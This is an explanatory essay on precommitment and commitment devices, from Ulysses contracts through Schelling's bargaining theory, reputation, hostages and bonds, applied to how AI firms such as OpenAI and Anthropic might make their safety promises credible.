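# Self-binding by AI firms: commitment devices from Ulysses contracts to constitutional entrenchment

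## What does it mean for a person or a firm to bind its future self?

Self-binding, or precommitment, means acting now to remove a later option, or to make it less attractive, because one expects to be tempted by it. A saver does this by putting money out of reach until Christmas. A founder does it by writing a purpose into a company's founding documents that successors will find hard to change. The philosopher Jon Elster gave the idea its modern form in 1979, two years after a pair of economists described a closely related problem in government policy. Lawyers have argued for much longer about whether a constitution is a form of self-binding. The idea now also applies to AI firms. The American AI developers OpenAI and Anthropic both began with promises about safety and public benefit, which may become much harder to keep once the technology sells.

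The standard example of self-binding comes from Homer's *Odyssey*. The goddess Circe warns Ulysses (Odysseus) that his ship will pass the Sirens, whose song lures sailors to their deaths. On her advice, he plugs his crew's ears with wax and has them tie him to the mast so that he can hear the song safely. He tells them beforehand to add more rope if he begs them to untie him. The Sirens offer him knowledge of everything that happens on earth. He wants to go to them and signals for the crew to release him, but they keep rowing, and two of them tighten the ropes. They untie him once the song is out of hearing.

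Most of the later theory is already in this scene. Ulysses foresees, on good advice, that he will soon want something he does not want now, and he acts before the change comes. The ropes take an option away from him, whereas a resolution would only have reminded him of his plan. He tells his crew in advance to ignore any later order to release him. The wax keeps them from hearing the song that will win him over. The binding ends at a moment everyone on board can recognise.

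A Ulysses contract is an agreement that asks others to hold a person to an earlier wish, even if that person later objects. The practice is old. Elster, in *Explaining Social Behavior*, quotes the Roman philosopher Seneca on people who know they are unreasonable when sick and "give orders that in times of illness they are not to be obeyed." The helpers have the difficult job. In *Ulysses Unbound*, Pelc says he likes to ask his graduate students how the shipmates know which Ulysses to trust. Homer's crew can decide fairly easily because a goddess has vouched for the danger. People whom a company's founders ask to guard a promise will rarely have such good evidence.

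### Elster's definition

Elster's first book on the subject, *Ulysses and the Sirens* (1979), presents self-binding as a technique for people who are weak and know it. They cannot do the rational thing directly, so they get there by an indirect route. The book contains no definition proper, as Rothwell (2025), in *Ulysses Rebound*, points out, but it sets five conditions that any definition should respect:

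1. The person carries out one decision at an earlier time in order to raise the probability of carrying out another decision later.
2. If the earlier act changes the options available later, the new set must not simply include the whole of the old one.
3. The earlier act sets up some causal process in the outside world.
4. The earlier act meets less resistance than the later decision would have met without it.
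5. The person does something, as opposed to omitting to do something.

The first condition rules out luck. A smoker who deliberately stops buying cigarettes has bound herself, but one who goes an afternoon without smoking because she forgot the packet at home has not. The third rules out resolutions, which Elster calls decisions to decide. He does not think they always fail, but a person who needs a device has usually seen a few fail already. The fourth explains why timing matters so much, since it is easier for Ulysses to accept the ropes a mile from the Sirens' island than to resist their song once he is beside it.

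Verbeek's *Rational Self-Commitment* (2007) restates Elster's account in terms of sets. A person commits herself if she acts at time 1 so that her alternatives at time 2 are a proper subset of what they would otherwise have been, and if that act is easier and less burdensome than doing the right thing unaided at time 2. Read strictly, this definition excludes penalties, because someone facing a fine can still pay it and do as she likes. Elster's later, broader account covers any act on the external world that one "cannot instantly and costlessly" undo, to adapt his phrase, and that makes giving in less likely. The broader account is more useful for companies, which can seldom remove an option but can quite often make it slow or expensive.

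One objection to Elster comes from the legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron, whose argument Rothwell discusses. Waldron considered a drinker who hands his car keys to a friend, and questioned whether the drinker has set up a causal process, since the friend must still judge, at midnight, whether to hand the keys back. Rothwell answers that the drinker wanted to lose control over that decision, and this seems right. But Waldron's point matters for companies, because the strongest devices open to them also depend on the judgement of some trustee, judge or public official, and can be no better than that judgement.

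Verbeek objects that Elster gives a plain decision no weight. People make plans because they will be rushed later and may judge badly, and having made a plan is itself a reason to stick to it. This leads Verbeek to the case of Mark, an eleven-year-old who finds girls repellent but has noticed that slightly older boys seek them out. Mark can predict his change of preference about as well as Ulysses could. Yet he has no reason to swear off girls for life, because he expects a real change in what is good for him, whereas Ulysses distrusts his later judgement. The difference is obvious with an eleven-year-old, but it will be disputed when executives drop a safety promise ten years after their firm's founding. The executives will say, perhaps sincerely, that what is good for the firm has changed, and their critics will say that the executives' judgement has failed.

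### Reasons and devices

The main analytical idea of Elster's second book on the subject, *Ulysses Unbound*, is to separate people's reasons for binding themselves from the devices they use (Elster 2000, *Preface and Acknowledgments*). The opening chapter, *Ulysses Revisited* (Elster 2000), lists the reasons as passion, preference change and two kinds of time inconsistency.

People may bind themselves to guard against passions such as anger and fear, or the effects of drink, which distort a choice for a while and then fade. They may also do so because of time inconsistency, which means that the plan that looks best today stops looking best when the time comes to carry it out. This can happen without passion, either because of how a person weighs the present against the future or because other people anticipate what he will do. Another motive is strategic gain, since giving up an option sometimes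 makes a threat or a promise believable. Someone may bind himself *to* anger so that others give way, or burn a bridge so that an enemy can see he will not retreat.

Most of the devices are everyday ones. A person can remove the tempting option, as members of a Christmas savings club do when they put money where the club allows no early withdrawal. She can also attach a penalty to it. Some weight-loss programmes take a deposit and return it only if the client loses a set amount of weight, and sometimes a failed client's money goes to the political cause he most dislikes. A drinker can impose a delay by keeping liquor in a safe with a timer. People can also avoid information. A diner who craves cake when he sees it can pick a restaurant without a dessert trolley, and Seneca says that Julius Caesar burned letters other Romans had written to his rival Pompey rather than risk becoming angry.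 Elster also lists premiums, which are extra rewards for holding out, such as the higher interest on an account that penalises early withdrawal.

His most instructive case combines several of these. A cocaine addiction centre in Denver offered doctors the chance to write a letter to the state medical board confessing to drug use and asking it to revoke their licence. The centre posted the letter automatically if the doctor tested positive. A doctor could get the letter back by submitting a notarised declaration and waiting two weeks. Anyone who changed his mind during the two weeks and later wanted out again had to start a new two-week wait. Many patients began this process, but none let the two weeks run out.

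The arrangement could be revoked, but it held because the penalty was ruinous, a laboratory test triggered it, and the exit took longer than the craving lasted. The last feature may not carry over to business. A craving for cocaine can pass within two weeks, but pressure from investors and competitors can last for years, and a company that only has to wait out a notice period can plan for it.

People also try to bind themselves with private rules, without any outside device. Elster used to stay on his bicycle up a steep hill by telling himself that if he got off today, he would get off every day. He regards this as magical thinking that happens to work. But such rules erode when the person who must obey them also interprets them. The philosopher Immanuel Kant allowed himself one pipe after breakfast, but over time he bought bigger pipes. A safety policy that a company writes, interprets and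 amends on its own is more like Kant's rule than the letter in Denver.

### How a preference reverses

Sarver (2024), in *Present-Biased Preferences*, illustrates time inconsistency with a choice between $100 now and $110 in four weeks. Many people take the $100. When the same people choose between $100 in 26 weeks and $110 in 30 weeks, they typically prefer to wait for the $110, even though the difference is still four weeks and $10.

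The standard economic model cannot produce this pattern. It multiplies each week's satisfaction by a constant discount factor δ for every week of waiting, so pushing both payments back by 26 weeks shrinks both values in the same proportion and leaves their order alone. A small change fixes the problem. Let u₀ be satisfaction today, u₁ satisfaction next week, and so on, and let total value be

U = u₀ + β(δu₁ + δ²u₂ + δ³u₃ + …),

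where β is a number below 1 that marks down everything except the present. This is present bias. Sarver sets β at one half and δ at 1, and lets each dollar count as one unit of satisfaction.

| When the person decides | Value of $100 in week 26 | Value of $110 in week 30 | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Week 0 | 50 | 55 | Wait for the $110 |
| Week 26 | 100 | 55 | Take the $100 |

Only time passes between the two rows. The person learns nothing new and suffers no fit of passion. In week 0 both payments are in the future, so β halves both and the person prefers the larger one. In week 26 the $100 is available immediately, so β halves only the larger payment. Sarver warns that the money example rests on strong assumptions, including that nobody can borrow and that everyone trusts the later payment to arrive. He thinks the intuition still holds, and points out that experiments with unpleasant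 work and other costs that fall on specific dates give the same result under weaker assumptions.

At week 0, this person values waiting only $5 more than taking the $100, so she would pay at most $5 to lock in her plan to wait. By week 26, she values taking the $100 immediately $45 more than waiting, so an immediate penalty would have to be at least $45 to stop her. In this model, a delay would also stop her, without any penalty. If the $100 arrived a week after she asked for it, both payments would again be in the future at week 26, so she would compare 50 with 55 and wait.

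Without a commitment device, knowing about one's own weakness can make things worse. Elster imagines a bottle of wine that would give 2.75 units of pleasure this year, 5 next year and 9 the year after, to a drinker who divides a pleasure t years away by 1 + t. This year, those options are worth 2.75, 2.5 and 3 to him. A naive drinker therefore plans to wait two years, but after one year he prefers 5 now to 9 divided by 2, so he drinks the wine and gets 5. A sophisticated drinker foresees that he will weaken, rules out the third year, and compares 2.75 with 2.5. He opens the bottle at once and gets only 2.75. Elster notes that some alcoholics reason this way. The remedy is to ask the seller to store the bottle.

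### A government that means well

Present bias arises within one person's mind, but time inconsistency can also occur when nobody is impatient or weak-willed. In *Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977), the economists Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott assume a government that wants what its citizens want, knows how its policies work and looks far ahead. It still does worse by choosing the best action at each moment than it would by following a fixed rule.

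Their simplest example is a flood plain. The government would prefer that nobody build houses there, and it announces that it will not pay for dams and levees. If people believed this, they would build elsewhere. But they can predict that a well-meaning government will want to protect the houses once they are built, so they build there anyway, and the army's engineers then build the levees.

Patents raise the same problem in reverse. A government promises inventors a temporary monopoly to encourage inventions, but once an invention exists, the best policy is to let everyone copy it. If the government did that every time, there would soon be few new inventions.

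The general argument needs two periods. In the first, citizens act partly on what they expect the government to do in the second. When the second period arrives, a government choosing afresh treats those earlier actions as fixed, so it ignores the effect its second-period policy had on them through expectations. Unless that effect is zero or does not matter to anyone's welfare, the choice that is best at the moment is part of a plan that is worse overall.

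Kydland and Prescott's main application is inflation. In their model, unemployment falls below its natural rate only when inflation is higher than people expected, so the government is tempted to create unexpected inflation. People know about the temptation and expect higher inflation, so the government fails to surprise them. The country ends up with more inflation and the same unemployment it would have had with stable prices.

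"Rules Rather than Discretion" argues that policymakers should lack discretion because no mechanism makes future policymakers consider how expectations about them shape behaviour today, not because policymakers are "stupid or evil." One possible mechanism it suggests is for Congress to legislate rules for monetary and fiscal policy that take effect only after two years, with faster changes allowed in emergencies. It also recommends keeping the rules simple, so that any deviation is obvious.

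An AI firm's promise is more like the patent than the flood plain. A young laboratory that promises to put safety ahead of revenue can soon attract researchers who would not otherwise have joined, and perhaps donors and more sympathetic officials. Only later does it have to give up revenue to keep the promise, and by then it can break the promise without losing what it has already received. Reputation reduces the problem, since next year's recruits can see how the firm treated this year's. But the problem can arise even if no executive is greedy or weak-willed, so founders of good character do not solve it.

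### When the future self is someone else

Kydland and Prescott write of future policymakers, who may not be the people who made the plan. The people in a company change too, as staff leave, owners sell their shares and directors finish their terms. A company can therefore break a promise in year ten without anyone having changed their mind, because the people then in charge may never have made the promise and may have wanted something else all along.

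The word "self" fits a group less well than it fits a person. Rothwell quotes Elster's later warning that it can be very misleading to treat collectives as "individuals writ large." Elster came to doubt that constitutions are acts of self-binding, since those who write them mostly bind others. He argued that a divided person still has a part that is in charge and can plan against the impulsive parts, while a society has no such part. A company falls between the two. Its board is in charge, but the board's members change, and other people can often replace them. A founder can also dismiss the people meant to enforce a commitment, whereas Ulysses could not dismiss his crew while he was tied to the mast.

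OpenAI's operating company and Anthropic are both Delaware corporations, so Delaware's versions of some basic company-law terms matter most here. The board of directors manages the corporation's business or oversees those who do. Its powers include hiring and firing the executives, according to Delaware Corporate Law's *The Delaware Way*. A stockholder owns shares in the company, usually votes for directors, and has a say over some major transactions. Fiduciary duty is the directors' legal obligation to act loyally and carefully for the corporation and its stockholders. Delaware courts will not normally second-guess a careful, good-faith decision by a board without conflicts of interest.

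The charter, or certificate of incorporation, is the founding document that a company files with the state. It must state the company's purpose, though under the Delaware Code "any lawful act or activity" is enough. A public benefit corporation is a for-profit company whose charter states a more specific purpose, including a public benefit. Its directors must balance that benefit with the stockholders' financial interests and the interests of those whom the company's conduct materially affects.

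The word "must" in that last definition is weaker than it looks. Under the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* subchapter, directors owe no duty to members of the public on account of the stated benefit. Only stockholders can sue to enforce the balance, and they must together own at least 2 percent of the shares. In a listed company, the threshold is 2 percent or $2 million worth of shares, whichever is less. This is hardly binding by Elster's second condition, because directors may weigh more things than before but still have nearly every option they had.

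OpenAI and Anthropic have both combined the public benefit corporation with other arrangements. OpenAI's founders set it up as a nonprofit in 2015 and said it would develop AI for the benefit of humanity as a whole, free from the need to produce a financial return. Its business is now a public benefit corporation under a nonprofit foundation. Anthropic, founded in 2021, is a public benefit corporation whose stated purpose is to develop advanced AI responsibly for the long-term benefit of humanity. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust holds a special share that lets it elect a majority of the board. Neither company had a commercial product when its founders made their first promises. OpenAI also had early turnover. Elon Musk, one of its founders, left the board in 2018, and Anthropic's founders were former OpenAI employees.

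## How does giving up options make a promise believable?

The people who first joined or funded OpenAI and Anthropic had to act on promises that neither company yet had much reason to break. They needed those promises to be credible. A promise is credible if the promisor will have reason to keep it when the time comes, and others can see that. Kydland and Prescott's government could not make such a promise just by meaning well. In the 1950s, the American economist Thomas Schelling worked out that a promisor can also make a promise credible by giving up options. He had the idea in graduate school while reading reviews of an early book on game theory, the mathematical study of choices that depend on other people's choices. As Schelling recalled in *Bargaining as Binding Oneself*, he then spent five years in foreign-aid and military negotiations, where he kept seeing it in practice.

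### Weakness as strength

In *An Essay on Bargaining*, Schelling (1956) imagines a man haggling over a house that the seller knows is worth $20,000 to him. He says he will pay only $16,000, but she has no reason to believe him, because he would rather pay $19,000 than lose the house. So he makes an enforceable bet with a third party, under which he forfeits $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. Buying at $19,000 would have left him $1,000 ahead, but now it would leave him $4,000 behind. Once the seller sees the bet, she can either accept $16,000 or lose the sale.

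The buyer wins because he has made one of his own options worse. Union leaders who want a wage of $2 may do something similar by stirring up their members before the talks until the leaders could not accept $1.60 even if they wanted to. Diplomats can point to a law that fixes their position and a Congress that will not meet again in time to change it. Schelling wrote that "weakness is often strength," because when one side cannot retreat, the other has to concede to get a deal.

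Ulysses bound himself to guard against his own weakness of will, and the ropes would have held him whether or not the Sirens knew about them. The buyer, who has no such weakness, gives up options only to influence the seller, so his bet is useless unless the seller knows about it.

The essay became a chapter of *The Strategy of Conflict*, first published in 1960. In the book, Schelling (1980) reduces commitments, threats and promises to a single move, in which a player visibly and irreversibly lowers some of his own payoffs. He must do so before the other side moves, while he can still influence its choice.

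Announcing that an option has been given up does not prove it to the other party. For example, a person can mail a signed cheque, but he cannot prove over the telephone that the signature is genuine.

It is hard to make a commitment irreversible. The seller could offer the third party who holds the buyer's bet a little money to cancel it. He would probably accept, because he gets nothing if she sells at $16,000. The buyer could protect himself by betting with so many people that she could not afford to approach them all, or by betting with a specialist whose business depends on never renegotiating. An AI firm that asks an outsider to enforce its promise has the same problem, because its investors can make the outsider a similar offer.

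Timing matters because both sides can bind themselves. If the seller has already bound herself to take no less than $19,000, the buyer's bet only guarantees no sale. A firm's promise likewise has to be binding before people rely on it, because afterwards the firm has much less to gain from binding itself.

Schelling adds that a commitment should leave as little room for judgement as possible. In 1950 the agency that ran the Marshall Plan, the American programme of aid to postwar Europe, announced that it would give more aid to countries with sound policies and less to the others. But it had not yet set the baseline amounts, and it planned to do so by judgement rather than by formula. Nobody could tell afterwards whether a country had gained or lost anything, so the announcement was hard to believe.

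### How a promise differs from a threat

Someone who makes a threat says he will do something he would rather not do when the time comes, such as ramming a car that does not give way. A promise may also commit a person to something he will later want to avoid, but the other party welcomes it. Schelling points out that a threat has to be carried out when it fails, while a promise has to be kept when it succeeds. Once the promisor has the recruits or the money, he still has to do what he said, so he should expect to be tempted to break his word even when everything has gone to plan.

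A bet and a promise also give the other party different powers. The buyer's bet works only if the seller cannot release him from it, whereas the person who receives a promise can enforce it or release the promisor. Schelling's example is a corporation's legal "right" to be sued, without which few people would lend it money. He also imagines a kidnapper who would like to free his victim but fears that the victim will talk. The victim would gladly promise silence, but he can make the promise binding only by confessing to something that exposes him to blackmail, or by doing such a thing in front of the kidnapper. Only stockholders can sue a public benefit corporation over its stated purpose, so the public has no comparable way to enforce it.

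Enforcing a promise requires an authority that can punish and a way to tell whether the promise was broken. When people cannot see the thing they care about, they have to bargain over something they can see. A politician who buys votes in a secret ballot cannot check how anyone voted, so he may pay only if he wins. Similarly, outsiders cannot see how careful a laboratory is when it makes a safety promise, but they can see whether it published its test results before releasing a model.

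### Schelling's devices

The most drastic device is to destroy the option. Schelling mentions a driver who intimidates others by going too fast to stop. He also discusses a man who has a bear by the tail and dares not let go. The bear could win its release by pulling out its own teeth and claws. Firms can rarely do anything so final, because they can rebuild or buy back most of what they give up.

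A penalty is more flexible than giving up an option, but it has to be large enough to outweigh the gain from breaking the commitment. In one of Schelling's examples, a player would gain 2 by abandoning his commitment. A penalty below 2 would only leave him worse off, because his rival can see that he will give in anyway. Bonds and hostages are penalties that a promisor sets up in advance.

Delegation means handing the decision to an agent with different incentives. An insurance company can threaten to sue more convincingly than a private driver, because it has a reputation to protect for future accidents. In another of Schelling's examples, a player who moves second gets 1, because his rival can predict that he will give way. If he irrevocably hands his move to an agent who always does better by standing firm, the rival gives way instead and the player gets 5, or 3 if he has to pay the agent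 2.

Schelling had heard that in countries without a strong tradition of business honesty, some firms deliberately chose a few partners or directors from a culture that prized it. An AI firm can try something similar by giving an outside enforcer, a person or body outside management such as a trust or foundation, the power to hold it to its promise. The people in this role should not own the firm's shares or suffer when its revenue falls. As in the numerical example, the firm has to hand over the decision irrevocably, or it can take the decision back when it matters.

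Dividing a promise into instalments also helps make it believable. Suppose two people each agree to give $1 million to the Red Cross if the other does. Whoever pays second will be tempted to cheat, so neither wants to pay first. If they take turns paying small amounts, neither risks more than one instalment, and each can stop as soon as the other does. Instalments suit a promise that a firm keeps gradually, such as one to spend money on safety research, but do not help with a promise about a single decision, such as whether to release a dangerous model.

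### A trust game

A simple game shows the effect a penalty can have. Someone, such as a researcher with a job offer, decides whether to trust a firm. If she does, the firm decides whether to keep its promise.

| What happens | The firm gets | The other party gets |
|---|---|---|
| The other party withholds trust | 0 | 0 |
| The other party trusts, and the firm keeps its promise | 2 | 2 |
| The other party trusts, and the firm breaks its promise | 3 | −1 |

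The firm chooses last. Once the other party has trusted it, the firm gets 3 by breaking its promise and 2 by keeping it, so it would break the promise. The other party expects this, so she withholds her trust and gets 0 rather than −1. Both end up with 0 when both could have had 2, so the firm is 2 worse off because it is free to break its word. *Corporate Culture and Economic Theory* (Kreps, 1990) uses a similar game, in which each side gets 1 if the seller honors the buyer's trust, and the seller gets 2 and the buyer −1 if the seller breaks it. Trust fails in that game for the same reason.

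Now suppose the firm loses an amount p if it breaks its promise. Breaking it then brings in 3 − p, which is less than 2 whenever p is above 1. With a penalty of 1.5, the firm would get 1.5 by breaking its promise and 2 by keeping it, so it keeps it. The other party trusts the firm, each of them gets 2, and nobody pays the penalty. With a penalty of only 0.5, the firm would still break its promise, because doing so would bring in 2.5. The right to be sued is therefore valuable to the firm, which should be willing to pay anything up to 2 to put itself under an adequate penalty.

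The penalty has to be higher if breaches often go unnoticed. If the enforcer catches only one breach in four, p has to exceed 4. The game also leaves out third parties who suffer when the firm breaks its promise, and the two players may settle for a weaker promise than those people would want.

Someone also has to impose the penalty. In *Learning from Schelling's Strategy of Conflict*, Myerson (2009) argues that relying on a court, or any other part of the state, leaves unexplained why state officials would do their own jobs as promised. He answers that officials hold privileged positions and can expect to lose them if they fail to do their jobs.

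### Reputation

Reputation is the cheapest device, since it needs no court, trustee or deposit. A firm that breaks its word loses the benefit of being trusted later. Let G be what it gains by breaking the promise, r the value of being trusted in each later period, and δ the weight it puts on the next period, as in Sarver's formula. If nobody ever trusts the firm again after a breach, it loses

δr + δ²r + δ³r + … = δr/(1 − δ).

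The firm keeps its promise if G is no larger than this. With r = 10, reputation is enough to keep the firm to its promise for G up to 90 when δ is 0.9, but only up to 10 when δ is 0.5. If the firm also had Sarver's present bias, with β = 0.5, those limits would be halved.

Cabral (2005), in *The Economics of Trust and Reputation*, derives the same condition for a seller whose customers cannot judge a product until they have bought it. A product that works sells for 1 and costs e to make, while a dud costs nothing. The seller gains e by cheating once and loses 1 − e in every later period, so the condition simplifies to δ > e. Cabral then assumes that good products occasionally break. A permanent boycott after one failure would then ruin honest sellers too, so customers should boycott a seller only long enough to deter cheating, although honest sellers will still face some boycotts. If e is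 0.4, δ is 0.9 and one good product in five breaks, the boycott has to last two periods.

Reputation relies on other people to punish bad behavior. Myerson gives an example in which two players first play a game where each can gain 20 by being aggressive toward a friendly partner. They then play a second game, which can lead to a good relationship worth 50 to each player or a bad one worth 20. If both expect aggression in the first game to lead to the bad relationship, an aggressive player gains 20 now but loses 30 later, so both stay friendly as long as δ, the weight they give to later payoffs, is above two-thirds. The threat is believable because neither player can escape the bad relationship alone once both expect it.

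But they may not expect it. If customers like an AI firm's product, they may keep buying it after the firm breaks a safety promise. Then r is small, even if the firm's revenue is large.

### When reputation fails

Reputation keeps a firm to its promise only if preserving it is worth more than the largest temptation the firm faces, not just the average one. Cabral shows this with borrowers who could run off with a loan. Lenders can trust a borrower more easily when his projects earn a steady return than when the same average return comes in good and bad periods, because he has less reason to repay in a bad period. A firm might face modest temptations for nine years and an enormous one in the tenth. With r at 10, it would need a δ of at least 0.99 to turn down a prize of 1,000. Its good behavior in the first nine years would be poor evidence about the tenth, since even a much less patient firm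 would have behaved well then.

A leading AI firm could plausibly face such a prize. If it believed that its next model would put it permanently ahead of its competitors, G would be huge. It might also stop needing the trust of investors and recruits, which would shrink r. But a growing firm usually has more to lose, and if r rises as fast as G, reputation works as well as before. This is somewhat reassuring for everyday promises, but less so for a single decision with much higher stakes than any earlier one.

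Doubt about survival has a similar effect because it makes future payoffs count for less. Luna explains in *Repeated Games* that players who are unsure whether a relationship will continue multiply their ordinary discount factor by the probability that it will. If a firm with a δ of 0.9 has an 80 percent chance of surviving each period, its effective δ is 0.72, and the limit falls from 90 to about 26. With a 50 percent chance, the limit is about 8. A firm that expects its rivals to destroy it *if* it keeps its promise has even less reason to keep it, because doing so makes the firm less likely to survive long enough to benefit from a good reputation.

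Reputation can stop working entirely if everyone knows when the interaction will end. The textbook chapter *Reputation and Repeated Games* describes a chain store that faces possible competitors in 20 markets, one after another. The store's only reason to fight a competitor is to scare off later ones. No competitors remain after the last market, so the store will not fight there. Everyone knows this, so it gains nothing by fighting in the nineteenth market either, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier market, back to the first.

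People can also abandon a bad reputation. In Cabral's model, a seller who can create a new name for nothing will cheat, close down and reopen under another one, so buyers should trust only sellers who have sunk enough money into their current name. An AI firm cannot easily close and reopen this way, but its executives may be able to leave and raise money for a new company.

### The White House commitments

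Pledging a reputation also depends on publicity, because a firm risks nothing if the outcome stays secret, as Schelling notes. In February 2026, outsiders could see Anthropic drop its promise to pause, but they cannot check who inside a company has access to its model weights, the numbers a model learns in training, which a thief could use to run it.

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) tested how much outsiders can find out about whether AI companies keep their promises. Between July 2023 and July 2024, 16 companies signed eight commitments on matters such as security, watermarking and testing models for dangerous abilities. The commitments carried no penalties, and nobody set up a system to monitor them. The researchers used the commitments' own wording to write 30 yes-or-no indicators, then looked for evidence in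 what the companies themselves had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers separately scored every company on every indicator and agreed about three-quarters of the time. The whole team settled the other cases.

The average score was 53 percent. OpenAI scored highest with 83 percent and Anthropic was second with 80, while Apple, the last company to sign, scored 13. The companies did worst on securing model weights, with an average of 17 percent and 11 of the 16 scoring zero. Only Anthropic disclosed a programme for detecting insider threats.

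All 16 companies reported what their models can do, which is also good advertising. Only OpenAI and Anthropic met the standard for sharing information with the government, and only Google and the start-up Inflection met the standard for empowering their trust and safety teams. This fits the reputation condition, since companies seem to do best where keeping the promise requires little sacrifice.

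The evidence is weak, though, because the researchers scored only public disclosures. A company could keep a promise and still score zero if it published no adequate proof. Only one of the eight commitments was about public reporting, and companies have good reason to keep quiet about security. Some signatories hardly develop models, so they may have had few weights to protect. Other scores are generous, since companies with no audio or image models could get full marks for watermarking. High scores are also hard to interpret. The seven companies that signed first averaged 69 percent, against 45 percent for the eight that signed next, but Wang and colleagues suspect that the early signers' business practices fitted the commitments better, in which case the promise itself may have changed little.

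The missing evidence is also a problem for reputation, because a company earns no trust by protecting its weights if outsiders cannot tell whether it does. Companies' own safety policies are also hard to check. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) assessed 12 of them against 65 criteria and found the commitments so vague that it is hard to tell whether companies have kept them. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) compared six arrangements for governing AI and rated the leading laboratories' voluntary commitments the weakest in design, although these are one analyst's ratings.

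Wang and colleagues recommend that future commitments specify what evidence would show that a company has met them, and that companies report on what they have done, perhaps six months after signing. These reports would help outsiders notice a broken promise, but whether the company suffered for it would still depend on how the outsiders responded.

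## What can a firm pledge that it loses if it breaks its word?

A firm can make its promise depend less on the public's reaction by handing over something valuable in advance, to be forfeited if the firm breaks its word. Economists call the thing handed over a hostage, after the rulers who once secured treaties by sending their children to live with the other side. A hostage can deter the firm from breaking its promise even if the holder would gain nothing by keeping it. If the hostage is money, it is called a bond.

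### Williamson's hostages

Williamson (1983), in *Credible Commitments*, applied the idea to business contracts in which one side makes an investment that it cannot undo or put to another use. Suppose a supplier builds a factory that makes parts for a single customer. Once the factory is built, the customer can threaten to cancel unless the supplier lowers its price, because the supplier has nobody else to sell to. A supplier who expects this will refuse to build, or will charge extra for the risk. The customer can reassure the supplier by handing over something that it forfeits if it cancels. Researchers who give up other careers to join a safety-minded laboratory are in roughly the supplier's position.

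The best hostage is worth a lot to the giver, who then has a reason to keep his word, and little to the holder, who might otherwise be tempted to cheat. Williamson illustrated this with a story, which Parisi (2017) retells, about a king under siege who has to give up one of his two daughters as a hostage. He sends the uglier one because her captors will be less tempted to run away with her. Collateral, such as a mortgaged house, differs from a hostage in that both sides generally value it equally. Parisi applies the reasoning about hostages to golden parachutes, the payments that executives receive if they lose their jobs. If the payment is too generous, an executive may try to get himself dismissed.

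An AI firm should not promise its bond to whoever decides whether it has broken its word, because that party would gain from finding a breach. The money could instead go to a cause that neither side cares for, like the deposits of the failed dieters in Elster's example. But a holder who gains nothing from a forfeiture may not bother to enforce it, and the people harmed by the breach get no compensation.

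The holder also has to know what the hostage is worth to the giver. In the twelfth century, King Stephen of England held John Marshal's young son William hostage. John broke his word and prepared for a siege. When Stephen threatened to kill the boy, John replied that he still had the hammer and anvil to forge more sons. Friedman says in *The Hostage Problem* that Stephen had overestimated William's value to his father. Stephen could not bring himself to kill the boy, so it was also doubtful that the penalty would be carried out. A firm could similarly pledge a patent on a method it no longer uses, and outsiders might not notice.

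### Future profits as a bond

A firm that deposits nothing may still lose future sales if it breaks its word. Klein and Leffler (1981), in *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*, asked what could keep a seller honest if no court enforced its promises and its managers cared only about wealth. In their model, as in Cabral's, customers cannot judge quality before they buy, and a seller that cheats once loses all its later sales of high-quality goods.

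Even then, firms in a perfectly competitive market will cheat. Competition pushes the price of a good product down to the cost of making it, so an honest firm earns no extra profit in later years and has nothing to lose. To stay honest, it needs a price far enough above cost that the future profits it would lose outweigh the gain from cheating once. At an interest rate of 5 percent, an extra $100 million a year forever is worth $2 billion today, so a firm that would lose that income has no reason to cheat for a smaller gain. Adam Smith made a similar point in 1776 when he wrote that goldsmiths earn more than equally skilled workers because people trust them with precious metals. *The economics of franchise contracts* (Klein, 1995) applies the argument to franchises, whose owners behave well because they don't want to lose a stream of extra profit.

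High profits attract competitors, and firms may then spend the extra profit on advertising and other investments that a firm would lose if it closed. Klein and Leffler argue that sunk costs like these, but not recoverable ones, help guarantee good behavior. An AI developer's computer chips are therefore a weaker pledge than their price suggests, because it could sell or rent them to another developer. Its reputation is harder to sell, but it helps secure a safety promise only if customers would leave over a breach.

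### How large does a bond have to be?

Let G again be the gain from a breach, B the bond, and p now the probability that someone detects the breach and collects the bond. A firm that breaks its promise gains G and expects to lose p × B. The bond deters it only if

B > G/p.

If a firm would gain $2 billion (G) by breaking its pledge and the probability that it would then lose its bond is 0.25 (p), the bond has to exceed $8 billion to deter it. Because p includes the chance of actually collecting the bond, a breach that everyone knows about but nobody can prove counts as one that the firm gets away with.

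An honest firm can also lose its bond, perhaps because the pledge was vaguely worded or the arbitrator made a mistake. If the chance of this is 5 percent, an honest firm with an $8 billion bond expects to lose $400 million. It will agree to the bond only if the trust it gains is worth more than that loss plus the cost of tying up the money.

Wrongful forfeiture also weakens the deterrent, because a firm that may lose its bond anyway has less reason to keep its promise. If q is the chance that an honest firm loses its bond, breaking the promise raises that chance by only p − q, so the bond has to exceed G/(p − q). The table shows the effect when G is $2 billion and q is 5 percent.

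| Chance that a breach costs the firm its bond | Minimum bond if honest firms never lose theirs | Minimum bond if honest firms lose theirs 5% of the time | Honest firm's expected loss in that case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | $2 billion | $2.1 billion | $105 million |
| 50% | $4 billion | $4.4 billion | $222 million |
| 25% | $8 billion | $10 billion | $500 million |
| 10% | $20 billion | $40 billion | $2 billion |

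In the bottom row, an honest firm expects to lose as much as a dishonest one would gain by breaking its pledge, so few honest firms would sign. Better monitoring is a better first step than a larger bond because it reduces the bond required and makes the arrangement cheaper for honest firms.

The leading AI firms could afford some of these sums. Anthropic's initial public offering in November 2026 raised $81.3 billion and valued the company at about $1.5 trillion, according to *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026). But if breaking a promise would raise that value by a tenth, G would be $150 billion, and with p at 0.25 the bond would have to exceed $600 billion. Bonds therefore suit promises that a firm would gain only moderately by breaking, such as publishing test results on time. They are much less likely to stop a firm from releasing a model it expects will put it permanently ahead.

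### How escrow works

Someone has to hold whatever the firm pledges. In escrow, the firm places an asset with a third party who releases it only on stated conditions. Software companies have long used escrow for source code, the human-readable instructions programmers need to repair a program. A hospital that relies on a small developer's software wants access to the code if the developer goes out of business, but the developer wants to keep it secret.

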